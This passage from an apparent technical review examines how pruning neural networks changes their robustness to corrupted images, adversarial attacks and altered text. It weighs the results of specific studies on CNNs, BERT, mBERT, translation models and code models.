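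This argument explains why pruning can reduce accuracy on corrupted images but does not show that it must. If the gradient in the example were +0.5, removing the smaller weight would lower the loss on noisy images by 0.045. Since the first term can raise or lower the loss, one would expect erratic results, and Liebenwein and colleagues found that accuracy on corrupted images varied much more between runs than accuracy on clean ones. Pruning would consistently reduce accuracy on corrupted images if the loss curved more sharply on them, because the clean-data score would then underestimate how much removing each weight raises the loss.

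The approximation also holds only for small changes. Removing 90% of the weights is a large change, so the errors grow even on clean images. Retraining then moves the remaining weights away from the values at which the method computed its scores, so the scores become less and less informative about the finished network.

This explanation does not account for all the CIFAR-10 results. Learning-rate rewinding and edgepopup also select weights using only clean images, yet both improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. When Liebenwein and colleagues added corrupted images to training and retraining, ResNet-20 recovered most of its prune potential, as the explanation predicts. But the added images changed both which weights were removed and the values of those that remained, and the experiment does not show which change mattered. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to score the weights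 on corrupted images and retrain on clean ones, then do the reverse.

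## Adversarial perturbations of networks trained on ordinary data

Adversarial perturbations, unlike noise or blur, are designed for a particular network, so pruning the network also changes the attack. Most studies of how pruning affects adversarial robustness use networks trained only on ordinary images, which have little resistance to attack even before pruning. A strong attack with a large perturbation budget reduces the accuracy of both the dense and pruned networks to almost zero, so differences appear only under small budgets or weak attacks. Pruning affects networks trained on adversarial examples differently.

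### The 2018 disagreement

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018; a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied retraining) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks* that pruning made networks easier to attack. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for ten epochs, removed the smallest weights or filters in a single step, and fine-tuned for ten more epochs. They then kept the smallest network that still matched the dense one on clean images.

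| Test images | Dense | 98% of weights removed | 75% of filters removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 70.3% | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 30.4% | 11.3% | 16.5% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 13.6% | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under the weakest FGSM attack, the weight-pruned network was 23 percentage points less accurate than the dense one, although the two were equally accurate on clean images. PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01 broke all three networks, so its results cannot be used to rank them.

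A wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. Removing 94% of its weights lowered clean accuracy only from 95.2% to 94.7%, but it lowered accuracy under the weakest FGSM attack from 66.1% to 54.9% and under the strongest from 42.4% to 24.0%. The attack sizes are unclear because the table lists the MNIST budgets, while the text gives CIFAR-10 budgets of up to 8, presumably on the 0–255 pixel scale.

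Wang and colleagues suspect that pruning left the networks with too little capacity to keep their decision boundaries far from the images. They did not measure overfitting. Their explanation conflicts with the idea that spare parameters make a network fragile, since the networks with fewer parameters did worse here.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used two measures, r∞ and r₂. The first is accuracy under an attack that may change every pixel by up to ε. The second is the average straight-line (ℓ2) distance an attacker must move an image to change the prediction, with a distance of zero for images the network already gets wrong.

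They began with a linear classifier that separates two classes by the sign of wᵀx. Let t be its clean accuracy, and let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average correctly classified image in each class. If the classes are equally common and equally easy, then

r₂ = (t/2) · wᵀ(μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖w‖₂

r∞ ≤ (t/2) · wᵀ(μ₊ − μ₋) / (ε‖w‖₁)

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values and ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. An attacker who can change every pixel by ε can shift the score by up to ε‖w‖₁, which is the ε·m·n in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can shift it by only up to ε‖w‖₂.

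Small weights make up a much larger share of ‖w‖₁ than of ‖w‖₂. For example, removing the three smallest of the weights 0.80, −0.03, 0.41, −0.65, 0.02 and −0.10 reduces ‖w‖₁ from 2.01 to 1.86, or 7.5%, but reduces ‖w‖₂ only from 1.114 to 1.109, or 0.5%. Magnitude pruning should therefore help a linear classifier against ℓ∞ attacks and do almost nothing against ℓ2 attacks. However, the ℓ∞ formula gives only an upper limit, and raising that limit does not guarantee higher accuracy.

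Guo and colleagues tested the effect of pruning on linear classifiers of MNIST digits, removing a third of the remaining weights per round and retraining after each. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks rose with sparsity. The ℓ2 distance of adversarial perturbations stayed level or fell slightly. In the first round, it fell from 2.010 to 2.001 for classifiers that distinguish "1" from "7".

Deep networks did better than the linear theory would suggest. The researchers trained ten copies each of four networks: LeNet-300-100 (fully connected) and LeNet-5 (convolutional) on MNIST, and a VGG-like network and ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. They attacked the networks with FGSM, a randomised variant of FGSM, and two ℓ2 attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which search for the smallest change that alters the prediction. Under both kinds of attack, robustness rose with sparsity up to a threshold and then fell. Their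 theory for deep networks uses a bound on how fast the outputs can change (a Lipschitz constant), which shrinks on average as weights are pruned.

Penalising active units in training, instead of pruning weights, produced the same rise and fall. LeNet-300-100 scored 28.6% under FGSM without the penalty, 39.9% when 76% of the units feeding its last layer were inactive, and 21.0% when 95% were inactive.

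They also tested two heavily pruned networks from earlier work against their dense parents.

| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy under FGSM (dense → pruned) | DeepFool distance (dense → pruned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.21% | 26.6% → 38.2% | 1.39 → 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.07% | 78.9% → 67.9% | 2.72 → 1.74 |

Guo and colleagues found that robustness could start to fall sharply while clean accuracy held, especially under ℓ2 attacks, so they advise checking both when pruning aggressively. They did not measure overfitting.

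The two groups' results mostly agree where they overlap, although their conclusions sound opposed. The closest match is a small convolutional network on MNIST under FGSM with ε = 0.1. Its accuracy under attack fell by 23 points at 98% sparsity in Wang and colleagues' tests, and by 11 points at 99% in Guo and colleagues' tests. Guo and colleagues found gains at lower sparsities, for which Wang and colleagues give no results on ordinarily trained networks. Wang and colleagues chose the smallest network that kept its clean accuracy, which is close to the point where robustness tends to have fallen already.

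Differences in sparsity do not fully explain the disagreement. LeNet-300-100 gained 12 points under FGSM at 98% sparsity, where Wang and colleagues' network lost heavily. The two networks had different architectures and pruning schedules. Wang and colleagues pruned theirs in one step and then retrained it for ten epochs.

### One network at many sparsities

In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) combined four architectures, nine pruning methods and three attacks, with each attack at four strengths. The attacks were PGD, the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack, and an ℓ0 attack, which changes as few values in the image as possible. They removed half of the remaining weights per round until one in 64 was left, and averaged five runs of each experiment.

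The table shows accuracy for ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, after global magnitude pruning of individual weights.

| Test images | Dense | 50% sparse | 75% sparse | 87.5% sparse | 93.8% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.6% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| ℓ0, 120 changed values | 33.9% | 37.2% | 33.2% | 24.2% | 13.4% |
| ℓ2, ε = 20 | 34.5% | 34.3% | 32.7% | 30.9% | 23.6% |
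| PGD, ε = 1/255 | 34.8% | 37.7% | 34.7% | 25.8% | 15.8% |

A single network thus shows both of the 2018 results. Halving the weights raised accuracy slightly under two of these attacks, and removing 94% halved accuracy under PGD. Merkle and colleagues conclude that pruning need not reduce robustness and recommend removing a half to three quarters of the weights as a "sweet spot". They attacked only 256 test images for this network, so a gain of 3 percentage points is about eight images, and the gains at 50% sparsity are less certain than the losses at high sparsity.

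Clean accuracy peaked at 87.5% sparsity, where accuracy under PGD had already fallen by 9 points. If pruning improved robustness by reducing overfitting, one would expect both accuracies to improve together. Merkle and colleagues did not measure overfitting. Their own intuition is that adversarial examples may exploit "blind spots", regions where the network saw little training data, and that light pruning may remove a disproportionate share of the parts of the network that create them. They did not test this.

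Under the ℓ2 attack, at least one filter-pruning method beat the dense network even at high compression. Surprisingly, removing random filters worked best for the most heavily pruned networks, which cannot be due to a good choice of filters. Random removal also reduced accuracy on unperturbed inputs from 86.3% to 61.5% when 1/64 of the network remained.

### Removing filters and layers

Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, propose pruning as a defence. They removed filters, layers or both from networks trained on CIFAR-10, fine-tuned the pruned networks for 200 epochs on clean images, and attacked them with FGSM at ε = 8/255. They also tested them against common corruptions and an attack that covers the centre of the image with a black square.

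Removing 10% of the filters in ResNet-56 raised accuracy under the FGSM attack from 21.6% to 25.3% and clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Removing layers gave a similar gain of 3.2 points under FGSM, but removing both filters and layers gave only 0.4. MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, gained between 0.6 and 1.4 points, and VGG16 lost 2.2. The gain for ResNet-56 did not depend much on how the filters were chosen, since five scoring methods gave gains between 3.0 and 4.3 points.

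Jordao and Pedrini credit the gains to lower capacity and regularisation, citing earlier work in which pruning reduced overfitting. They do not report a gap between training and test accuracy for their own networks. Three of their results also fit the explanation poorly.

VGG16 improved the most on clean images, by 0.9 points, but was the only network to lose accuracy under FGSM after filter pruning. Across successive rounds of pruning, clean accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated (at most 0.31). For four fifths of the filters, removing that filter alone, without retraining, raised accuracy under FGSM while lowering clean accuracy by no more than one point. Removing one filter can hardly change how much a network has memorised. Any gain counted, however small, so the improvement in robustness may be very slight.

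Their comparison of training schedules raises a further doubt. They retrained the pruned ResNet-56 from new random weights, and it gained 3.6 points under FGSM with one training length and 1.6 with the other, against 3.7 for ordinary pruning and fine-tuning. A smaller network can therefore achieve most of the gain without weights from a trained parent, but changing the number of epochs shifts the result by 2 points, about half of the gain. They do not describe training a dense network for the same 200 extra epochs.

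Two later studies removed whole layers. In one, *When Layers Play the Lottery, all Tickets Win at Initialization* (2023), Jordao, de Araújo and colleagues removed blocks of layers from ResNet-32 and ResNet-56 before training. They compared seven pruned networks with their dense versions on CIFAR-10-C and on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set. The pruned network did worse in five of the 14 comparisons. Two of these were on CIFAR-10-C, by 0.05 and 0.16 points, and three were on CIFAR-10.2, by up to 1.95 points.

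Jordao and colleagues call the CIFAR-10-C images adversarial, but they are common corruptions, and the study includes no gradient-based attacks. It therefore provides little evidence on whether pruning raises or lowers robustness to adversarial perturbations. The results are also erratic, which suggests ordinary variation between training runs. ResNet-56 gained 3.73 points on CIFAR-10-C with four blocks removed and lost 0.16 with five, and the researchers found no pattern in the losses.

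Pons, Yamamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Layer Pruning Through Similarity Metric Perspective*, removed the layers whose absence least changed the network's internal representation of the images. They report that the pruned networks were more robust to corrupted images and FGSM attacks. They call pruning a defence on this basis, but note that further work should consider more attacks.

### How an attack can flatter the pruned network

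Several of these studies use FGSM as their only gradient attack, but a network can resist its single step without being robust. Suppose the loss along the direction of that step rises until the change reaches 0.015, then falls. With ε = 0.03, FGSM jumps past the peak and may land where the prediction is still correct, while PGD with steps of 0.005 turns back at the peak and stays near it. If pruning and retraining bend the loss this way, the pruned network looks more robust under FGSM but is just as easy to fool.

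The heavily pruned LeNet-300-100 of Guo and colleagues did better than the network it was pruned from under FGSM, a one-step attack, but worse under DeepFool, which takes several steps. The number of steps may be only part of the reason, because the two attacks also measure the size of a perturbation differently.

Attacks made on another model can be even more misleading. An adversary without access to a network may build adversarial images against a similar one and hope they also fool the target. Jordao and Pedrini tested this in both directions on ResNet-56, again with FGSM.

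| Network used to make the attack | Accuracy of the dense network | Accuracy of the pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 21.6% | 32.7% |
| Pruned | 33.9% | 25.3% |

When each network is tested on adversarial images made against it, the pruned network leads the dense one by 3.7 points. When all the images are made against the dense network, the pruned network leads by 11.1 points. When they are all made against the pruned network, the dense network leads by 8.6 points. Most of the pruned network's apparent advantage on images transferred from the dense network therefore comes from the mismatch between the two networks.

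Making the adversarial images on a third model removes this bias, but the attack is weak. Tian, Arbel and Clark (2019) took this approach in *Task-specific Deep LDA pruning of neural networks*. Their method scores each unit in the last hidden layer by how well its output separates the classes, traces those scores back through the network, and removes the filters that contribute little. To compare robustness, they made adversarial images on a ResNet-50 and tested the dense and pruned versions of Inception and VGG16 on them.

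On CIFAR-100, FGSM lowered the accuracy of the dense Inception network by 8.1 points and that of the pruned one by 7.4. NewtonFool, a multi-step attack, lowered accuracy by 6.1 points for the dense network and 3.9 for the pruned one. With Inception on a set of faces labelled by age, FGSM lowered the accuracy of both networks by 0.4 points, while NewtonFool lowered it by 4.5 points for the dense network and 1.7 for the pruned one. In the two tests of VGG16 on faces, FGSM lowered the accuracy of each version by at most 0.1 points, which is too little to show which is harder to attack.

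Tian and colleagues suggest that pruning leaves fewer irrelevant features for an attacker to exploit, and they credit lower overfitting for the pruned networks' resistance to random noise. They measured neither irrelevant features nor overfitting. Alternatively, the dense network may share more features with the ResNet-50 than the pruned one does. Images that exploit those shared features would then transfer better to the dense network, and the pruned one would seem more robust than it would under a direct attack.

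Transfer attacks can also fail to reveal a weakness. In the MNIST experiment of Wang and colleagues, the dense network had 59.6% accuracy and the 98%-sparse one 59.2% under an attack that used only the network's predictions, but their accuracies differed by 23 points under FGSM with direct access to the network.

A gradient can also vanish while the network stays fragile. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by 100 changes none of its predictions, so every adversarial image still works. But if the correct class led another class by 2 before, it now leads by 200, and the network assigns the other class a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, so the gradient of the loss becomes exactly zero, and FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow. If pruning followed by long retraining makes a network more confident, the same effect could hinder an attack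 on the pruned network but not on the dense one.

Merkle and colleagues state that this problem, known as gradient masking, does not arise with pruning, but they did not test the claim. Their Carlini–Wagner attack uses the raw scores and so avoids the rounding problem. Their heavily pruned networks also lost accuracy under PGD, whereas vanishing gradients would have made the attack less effective. Jordao and Pedrini's results are mildly reassuring too, because the direct attack on the pruned network did more damage than the transferred one. The reverse would have meant that the direct attack lacked a useful gradient.

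Tian and colleagues report only the drop in accuracy, which is hard to interpret when networks differ in clean accuracy. They chose pruned networks with clean accuracy similar to that of the dense ones, but the differences in drop are so small that even a slight gap in clean accuracy could matter. Under FGSM on CIFAR-100, the pruned network's accuracy dropped 0.7 points less than the dense network's. If its clean accuracy had been one point lower than the dense network's, its accuracy under attack would have been 0.3 points lower.

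### Removing the sensitive weights

In *Domain-Aware Pruning* (August 2026), Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini report by far the largest gains. They mainly aimed to help networks recognise objects in unfamiliar visual styles. They trained a ResNet-50 on several styles, held another back for testing, and then looked for weights that served only some of the styles.

Their method compares the gradient of the loss for each weight across the training styles. For two styles m and n, the signs of the gradients either agree (+1) or disagree (−1), and the sensitivity score is the average over all pairs with the sign reversed:

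S = −average of sign(gₘ) · sign(gₙ)

If three styles all push a weight upwards, S = −1, and the method tends to keep the weight. If two push up and one pushes down, one pair agrees and two disagree, so S = +1/3, and the method tends to remove it. The method learns a score λ for each weight during training, subtracts a multiple of S from λ, and keeps the weight if the difference is positive. The original weights never change, so the pruned network is a subset of the dense one.

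Sazdar and colleagues attacked the dense network and an 80%-sparse version on two datasets, PACS (seven classes) and OfficeHome (65 classes), at five perturbation budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. PGD took five steps at the two smallest budgets and ten at the others, with a step size of half the budget. The table gives accuracy for the dense network, then the pruned one.

| Attack | PACS, training styles | PACS, unseen style | OfficeHome, training styles | OfficeHome, unseen style |
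|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% → 96.2% | 84.4% → 85.2% | 82.0% → 78.3% | 67.3% → 62.2% |
| FGSM, 0.5/255 | 91.7% → 94.5% | 76.8% → 81.6% | 73.1% → 73.3% | 56.1% → 55.8% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 65.1% → 71.5% | 46.4% → 50.0% | 44.4% → 44.7% | 28.8% → 27.1% |
| PGD, 0.5/255 | 81.0% → 91.4% | 61.7% → 75.9% | 56.2% → 66.3% | 39.3% → 47.6% |
| PGD, 2/255 | 35.5% → 69.3% | 24.4% → 46.2% | 19.1% → 34.5% | 11.6% → 19.8% |
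| PGD, 8/255 | 5.7% → 12.4% | 4.4% → 4.1% | 2.5% → 4.1% | 1.9% → 2.3% |

The pruned network was nearly twice as accurate as the dense one on PACS under PGD at 2/255. On OfficeHome it was less accurate on clean images but much more accurate under PGD, so its advantage there cannot come from higher clean accuracy. Under weak FGSM on OfficeHome's unseen style, the pruned network lost 6.4 points of accuracy and the dense one lost 11.2, but the pruned network classified slightly fewer of the attacked images correctly.

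Sazdar and colleagues suggest that the weights that respond most to a change of style may also respond most to small changes in the pixels. If so, removing them would smooth the loss and leave an attacker fewer directions to use. They acknowledge that disagreement between styles and sensitivity to pixels are different, and they did not measure pixel sensitivity for the weights they removed.

They also describe sparsity as a regulariser. Their evidence is that accuracy on unseen styles peaked at moderate sparsity, and it does not include a comparison of training and test accuracy on images of the same kind. On OfficeHome at 80% sparsity, the pruned network was less accurate on the unseen style but more robust to the attacks, so better generalisation across styles does not explain its robustness to PGD.

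Some of the usual warning signs are absent. PGD did far more damage than FGSM, and accuracy fell close to zero at the largest budget, so the gradients were of some use to the attacker. But the attack ran for only ten steps, compared with the 40 that Merkle and colleagues used, and the researchers did not try attacking the raw scores or transferring adversarial images from the dense network. The pruned network's advantage was largest at middling budgets, which would happen if pruning merely slowed PGD down, but also if it gave real but limited robustness.

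The attack tests also lack a second pruned network for comparison. Sazdar and colleagues trained a version of their method without the sensitivity score, which found its mask from λ alone and did worse on unseen styles at high sparsity, but they did not attack it. If it had resisted PGD equally well, the gain would have come from sparsity or the extra training of the mask, not from the style-sensitive weights.

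## Dropped, altered and reworded text

Researchers test pruned language models by deleting, misspelling or replacing words in the input, or by rephrasing whole sentences. Pruned models have done far better than dense ones on some of these tests and worse on others.

### Deleting tokens at random

To test cleanly how pruning affects robustness to missing text, an experimenter could prune a model to several sparsities, randomly delete 10%, 30% or 50% of the tokens in each test sentence, and compare its accuracy with the dense model's at the same deletion rates. Published token-dropout experiments of this kind seem to be very rare, if any exist, so the evidence has to come from related tests in which researchers misspell, replace or rephrase the input of a pruned model.

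Token dropout measures how many separate clues a model can use. If a tester deletes three tokens at random from a ten-token sentence, a model whose answer depends on a single token loses it 30% of the time. A model that needs any one of three tokens loses all three only once in 120 trials on average. Pruning could help if the dense model relied on one memorised clue and the pruned model had to learn several. It could also hurt by removing the weights that carry the second and third clues.

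Token pruning reduces a transformer's computation by shortening its input (*Training Noise Token Pruning*, 2024) and removes no weights. In *Learned Token Pruning for Transformers* (2021), each layer drops the tokens whose importance scores fall below a learned threshold. This cut computation by up to 2.1 times with an accuracy loss of at most 1%. That result does not measure robustness to random token dropout, because the method drops the tokens it scores as least important. Transformers tolerate the random loss of only a few tokens.

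Some work on token pruning tests models by deleting tokens at random, and its experimental designs would suit a study of pruned weights. *Mask World Model* (2026) compares two robot-control models after deleting between 10% and 90% of their image tokens, in steps of ten points. Each model's score is its success rate with tokens missing divided by its success rate with all of them, averaged over the nine deletion rates and four sets of tasks. The two models, neither of which was a pruned version of the other, scored 0.648 and 0.629.

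*Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026) repeats the random deletion ten times for each question about an image. The model still answers some questions correctly after eight or more of the ten deletions and others after three or fewer, so a single deletion per question gives a noisy result. The deletion happens after the image encoder has run, when the remaining tokens may already contain information from their deleted neighbours, so it is a milder test than deleting words before a language model processes them. The paper uses "dense" for a model that receives every token, whether or not its weights have been pruned.

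Deleting a word can change the correct answer, so Moradi and Samwald checked such sentences by hand. Each check took about a minute, and they used only 200 sentences for each edit of this kind. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) combines deletion with scrambled letters in one test, so the effect of deletion alone is unclear. Both studies used unpruned models.

### Replaced names in 40 languages

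The largest gain on altered text from pruning comes from Ogueji, Ahia and colleagues (2022), in *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models*. They fine-tuned mBERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, to find the names of people, places and organisations in 40 of them. During fine-tuning they removed the smallest weights in steps, until between 50% and 98% of the weights were gone, and they averaged three runs. They altered the test sentences by replacing names with others of the same type, for example changing "It is found in Peru" to "It is found in Carbon Cliff, Illinois".

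They pruned the model in two ways. Partial pruning skipped the embeddings (the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary), while the other method pruned them too. The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's tagged names that are correct with the share of true names it finds.

| Test text and pruning method | Dense | 50% sparse | 70% sparse | 90% sparse | 98% sparse |
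|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names, embeddings kept | 0.880 | 0.883 | 0.876 | 0.849 | 0.762 |
| Replaced names, embeddings kept | 0.018 | 0.729 | 0.718 | 0.703 | 0.627 |
| Original names, embeddings pruned | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.874 | 0.834 | 0.711 |
| Replaced names, embeddings pruned | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.038 |

Partially pruned models beat the dense model on replaced names at every sparsity, but pruning the embeddings removed the gain. Ogueji and colleagues suspect that the dense model had overfitted to typical names and their contexts. In support, they found that the dense model did better in languages where more of the test names also appeared in training. But languages with more training data would tend to have both more shared names and better models.

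The dense model's score is hard to explain by overfitting alone. On English it fell from 0.847 to 0.014, although the words around each name were unchanged and should have helped. The gain from pruning also came all at once. The partially pruned model kept 82% or 83% of its original score at every sparsity from 50% to 98%, and early trials at 10% to 40% gave similar findings. If pruning gradually reduced memorisation, the share kept should rise with sparsity. A sudden jump from almost nothing could also mean that something went wrong in the dense model's training or testing, so the size of the gain deserves caution.

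The number of parameters cannot explain the result either. The embeddings hold 91 million of mBERT's 177 million parameters, so partial pruning at 98%, which leaves the embeddings intact, removes about 84 million parameters, and pruning everything at 50% removes about 88 million. The two models are nearly the same size, yet the partially pruned model scored 0.627 on replaced names and the fully pruned one scored 0.005. Pruning the embeddings might have caused the second model's failure by blurring the representation of rare words, which many of the replacement names contain, but the dense model also failed with its embeddings intact.

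On unaltered text, moderate pruning slightly improved scores for 26 of the 40 languages. The average gain at 50% sparsity was only 0.003. Ogueji and colleagues stress that the three languages with only 100 training sentences all benefited. But when the embeddings were left unpruned, one of the three, Yoruba, scored below the dense model at 50%, 70% and 80% sparsity and above it only at 90%.

### Translation from small training sets

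Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021), in *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, measured overfitting directly. They trained transformers with 60 million parameters to translate English into German, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, and pruned the smallest weights, including embeddings, during training. The training text came from religious magazines. One set of runs used all the available sentences, from 212,000 for Hausa to 1.9 million for German, and another used 200,000 per language.

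They then tested the models on text from other fields, including software documentation, web pages and Wikipedia. The sentences were unaltered, so this test measures transfer to new subjects, which is related to robustness to perturbation because both involve unfamiliar words. Up to 20% of the words in these test sets never appeared in training.

With 200,000 training sentences, the 90%-sparse models outperformed the dense ones on out-of-domain text in all four languages. The advantage disappeared when the models were trained on the full German dataset, which is nearly ten times as large.

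For German, Ahia and colleagues also sorted sentences by how common their words were in the training text. The table gives BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation, first for the dense model and then for the 90%-sparse one. The frequent test sentences are those from the magazines with the most common words, and the random ones are a sample of the rest.

| Words in the sentence | Training sentences | Frequent test sentences | Random test sentences |
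|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 62.0 → 24.9 | 31.4 → 29.5 | 22.4 → 23.1 |
| Middling | 80.1 → 26.8 | 35.4 → 34.7 | 24.0 → 23.6 |
| Common | 78.9 → 28.6 | 48.6 → 48.1 | 25.5 → 24.9 |

The dense model overfitted, scoring 40 to 56 points higher on training sentences than on random test sentences, while the sparse model scored only 2 to 4 points higher. On test sentences from the same magazines, however, the sparse model was better in only one of the six groups, by 0.7 points. Pruning almost eliminated memorisation, but the benefit appeared mainly on text from other fields. Human raters saw little difference on the magazine text. On a six-point scale, they rated the dense model 4.17 and the sparse model 4.06 on the frequent German sentences, and 4.77 and 4.85 on the Hausa ones.

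The view that pruning helps by reducing overfitting is most plausible for small training sets. A model with 60 million parameters has 300 per sentence when trained on 200,000 sentences, enough to store a great deal about each one, but only about 32 per sentence when trained on 1.9 million. Religious magazines also cover a narrow range of subjects, so details memorised from them are unlikely to help with a software manual. With enough data, the model memorises less, so pruning has less overfitting to reduce. This would explain why pruning loses its advantage on the full German data.

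Even here, the evidence does not show that the benefit is specific to pruning. A dense model with stronger dropout or a shorter training run might have memorised less and transferred just as well. Ahia and colleagues also found that pruning embeddings did not harm transfer, which conflicts with Ogueji and colleagues' results, possibly because the translation models started from random weights and their embeddings held no knowledge from earlier training to lose.

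### Attacks that replace words

Studies of BERT under adversarial attack mostly find the opposite. Attackers cannot change text continuously by following a gradient, so they search for substitutions that cause errors. TextFooler, a widely used attack, finds the words that matter most to the prediction and replaces them with synonyms until the prediction changes.

Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, compared dense and pruned BERT on film reviews (IMDB and SST-2) and news articles (AG News). They pruned by magnitude in rounds, reset the remaining weights to their pre-trained values, and fine-tuned again. The pruned models did worse than the dense ones under all three attacks on all three datasets, although their clean accuracy was at most a point lower.

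Their own method chooses the mask with attacks in mind. It looks for the mask m that minimises

max over δ of L(f(x + δ; m ⊙ θ), y) + λR(m)

θ is the set of weights in the fine-tuned BERT, δ is a small shift in the numbers that represent the input text, and R(m) estimates the share of weights kept, so a larger λ gives a sparser model. The weights stay fixed while the mask is trained. The surviving weights are then reset to their pre-trained values and trained as usual.

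The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under TextFooler, averaged over five runs. The sparsities are 20% for IMDB, 40% for AG News and 30% for SST-2.

| Model | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BERT | 94.1% / 12.2% | 94.7% / 14.9% | 92.0% / 5.0% |
| Magnitude pruning | 94.0% / 7.2% | 93.7% / 11.0% | 92.1% / 4.1% |
| Learned mask, no attacks | 93.4% / 5.4% | 94.5% / 8.8% | 91.2% / 3.5% |
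| Learned mask, with attacks | 93.8% / 55.6% | 94.9% / 28.5% | 90.9% / 26.7% |
| Full BERT, unwanted weights randomised | 93.7% / 13.4% | 94.9% / 21.8% | 92.0% / 15.7% |

Sparsity alone did not help, since a mask learned without attacks did worse than the dense model on every dataset. Zheng and colleagues tested magnitude pruning at the sparsity where their own method was most robust, which favours their method. But the gap of 48 points on IMDB is too large for that choice to explain.

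For the last row, Zheng and colleagues kept BERT at full size but randomized the weights the mask would have removed. This model resisted the attack better than ordinary BERT, by 7 points on AG News and 11 on SST-2. After ten epochs of fine-tuning instead of three, it reached 27.5% on SST-2, slightly above the pruned model. Some of BERT's pre-trained weights therefore seem to make it easier to fool, and randomizing them can help without making the model smaller.

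Later researchers disagree about what a 2021 study of compressed BERT models by Xu and colleagues found. Zheng and colleagues cite it as evidence that BERT becomes less robust when pruned and fine-tuned again, while Ogueji and colleagues cite it as evidence that pruning and quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision, make BERT more robust. Both could be right if the effect depends on the fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues also cite Du and colleagues (2021), who attribute the weakness of compressed models to overfitting on easy examples that a model can solve by a shortcut. In that account, pruning makes the overfitting worse.

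### Edited prompts for code models

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, removed 22% of the parameters from each of three related code-writing models with about seven billion parameters. They deleted rarely used vocabulary, whole layers and some of the units inside the remaining layers, choosing the cuts that least changed the model's predicted probabilities for the next token. They then edited the prompts of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, in four ways. The table shows how many percentage points the pruned models differed from their dense versions on the same edited prompts, as a range across the three models.

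| Edit | After pruning | After pruning and further training |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, such as extra newlines or tabs | −5.5 to −9.8 | −1.8 to −4.3 |
| Function names | −0.6 to −3.1 | +1.8 to +3.7 |
| Code syntax, such as unused code or swapped operands | −7.9 to −9.2 | −5.5 to −6.1 |
| Wording of the problem description | −3.7 to −4.3 | +0.6 to +2.4 |

On unedited prompts, pruning lowered these models' scores by about 1 to 3 points, so edits to layout and syntax hurt them much more than pruning alone did. After further training, they scored higher than the dense models on edits to function names and wording but still lower on edits to layout and syntax.

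Yang and colleagues credit the further training for the gains. This is probably right, because the dense models did not receive it. The gains are also small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 points, and the largest gain is six problems.

The drop in accuracy from ordinary to edited prompts would be a misleading measure of robustness here. The dense models scored about 77% on the ordinary prompts but up to 86.6% on prompts with edited syntax, so the edited prompts must be easier in some way. Comparing dense and pruned models on the same edited prompts avoids this problem.

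### Cutting rank to resist rewording

One of the larger reported gains on paraphrased questions came from a method that removes parts of a weight matrix without setting individual weights to zero. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a vector of length one, and the singular values σ give the size of each term, from largest to smallest. Keeping only the first k terms gives the closest possible matrix of rank k.

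The matrix with rows (2.1, 1.9) and (1.9, 2.1) has singular values 4 and 0.2. Rank reduction discards the smaller singular value, which changes all four entries to 2 and leaves no zeros. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights instead, so at 50% sparsity it would set the two entries of 1.9 to zero and leave the others unchanged. Rank reduction can save storage because an m × n matrix of rank k needs only k(m + n) numbers.

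Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, reduced the rank of one matrix at a time in trained language models, without retraining. They searched over the layer, the type of matrix and the share of the rank to keep, picked the best combination on a fifth of the data, and tested it on the rest. On questions about facts from Wikidata, cutting one matrix in the last layers of the six-billion-parameter GPT-J to 1% of its original rank raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%. RoBERTa and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 each gained only 2 points on the same questions.

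The dataset includes three paraphrases of each question, and Sharma and colleagues measured the share of questions for which GPT-J answered all of them correctly. Among questions it had already answered correctly, this share rose by about 24.8 percentage points. Those questions make up only about 13% of the dataset, so the gain amounts to roughly 3% of all questions. The reduction slightly worsened GPT-J's perplexity on ordinary text, from 4.8 to 5.0.

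Most of the newly corrected answers concerned facts that are rare in GPT-J's training data. Before the reduction, GPT-J often answered these questions with a common word such as "the". When the researchers kept only the terms that the reduction removes, the model gave common words or wrong answers of the right kind, such as the wrong language for a person's mother tongue. Sharma and colleagues infer that the small terms add noise that masks weakly learned facts.

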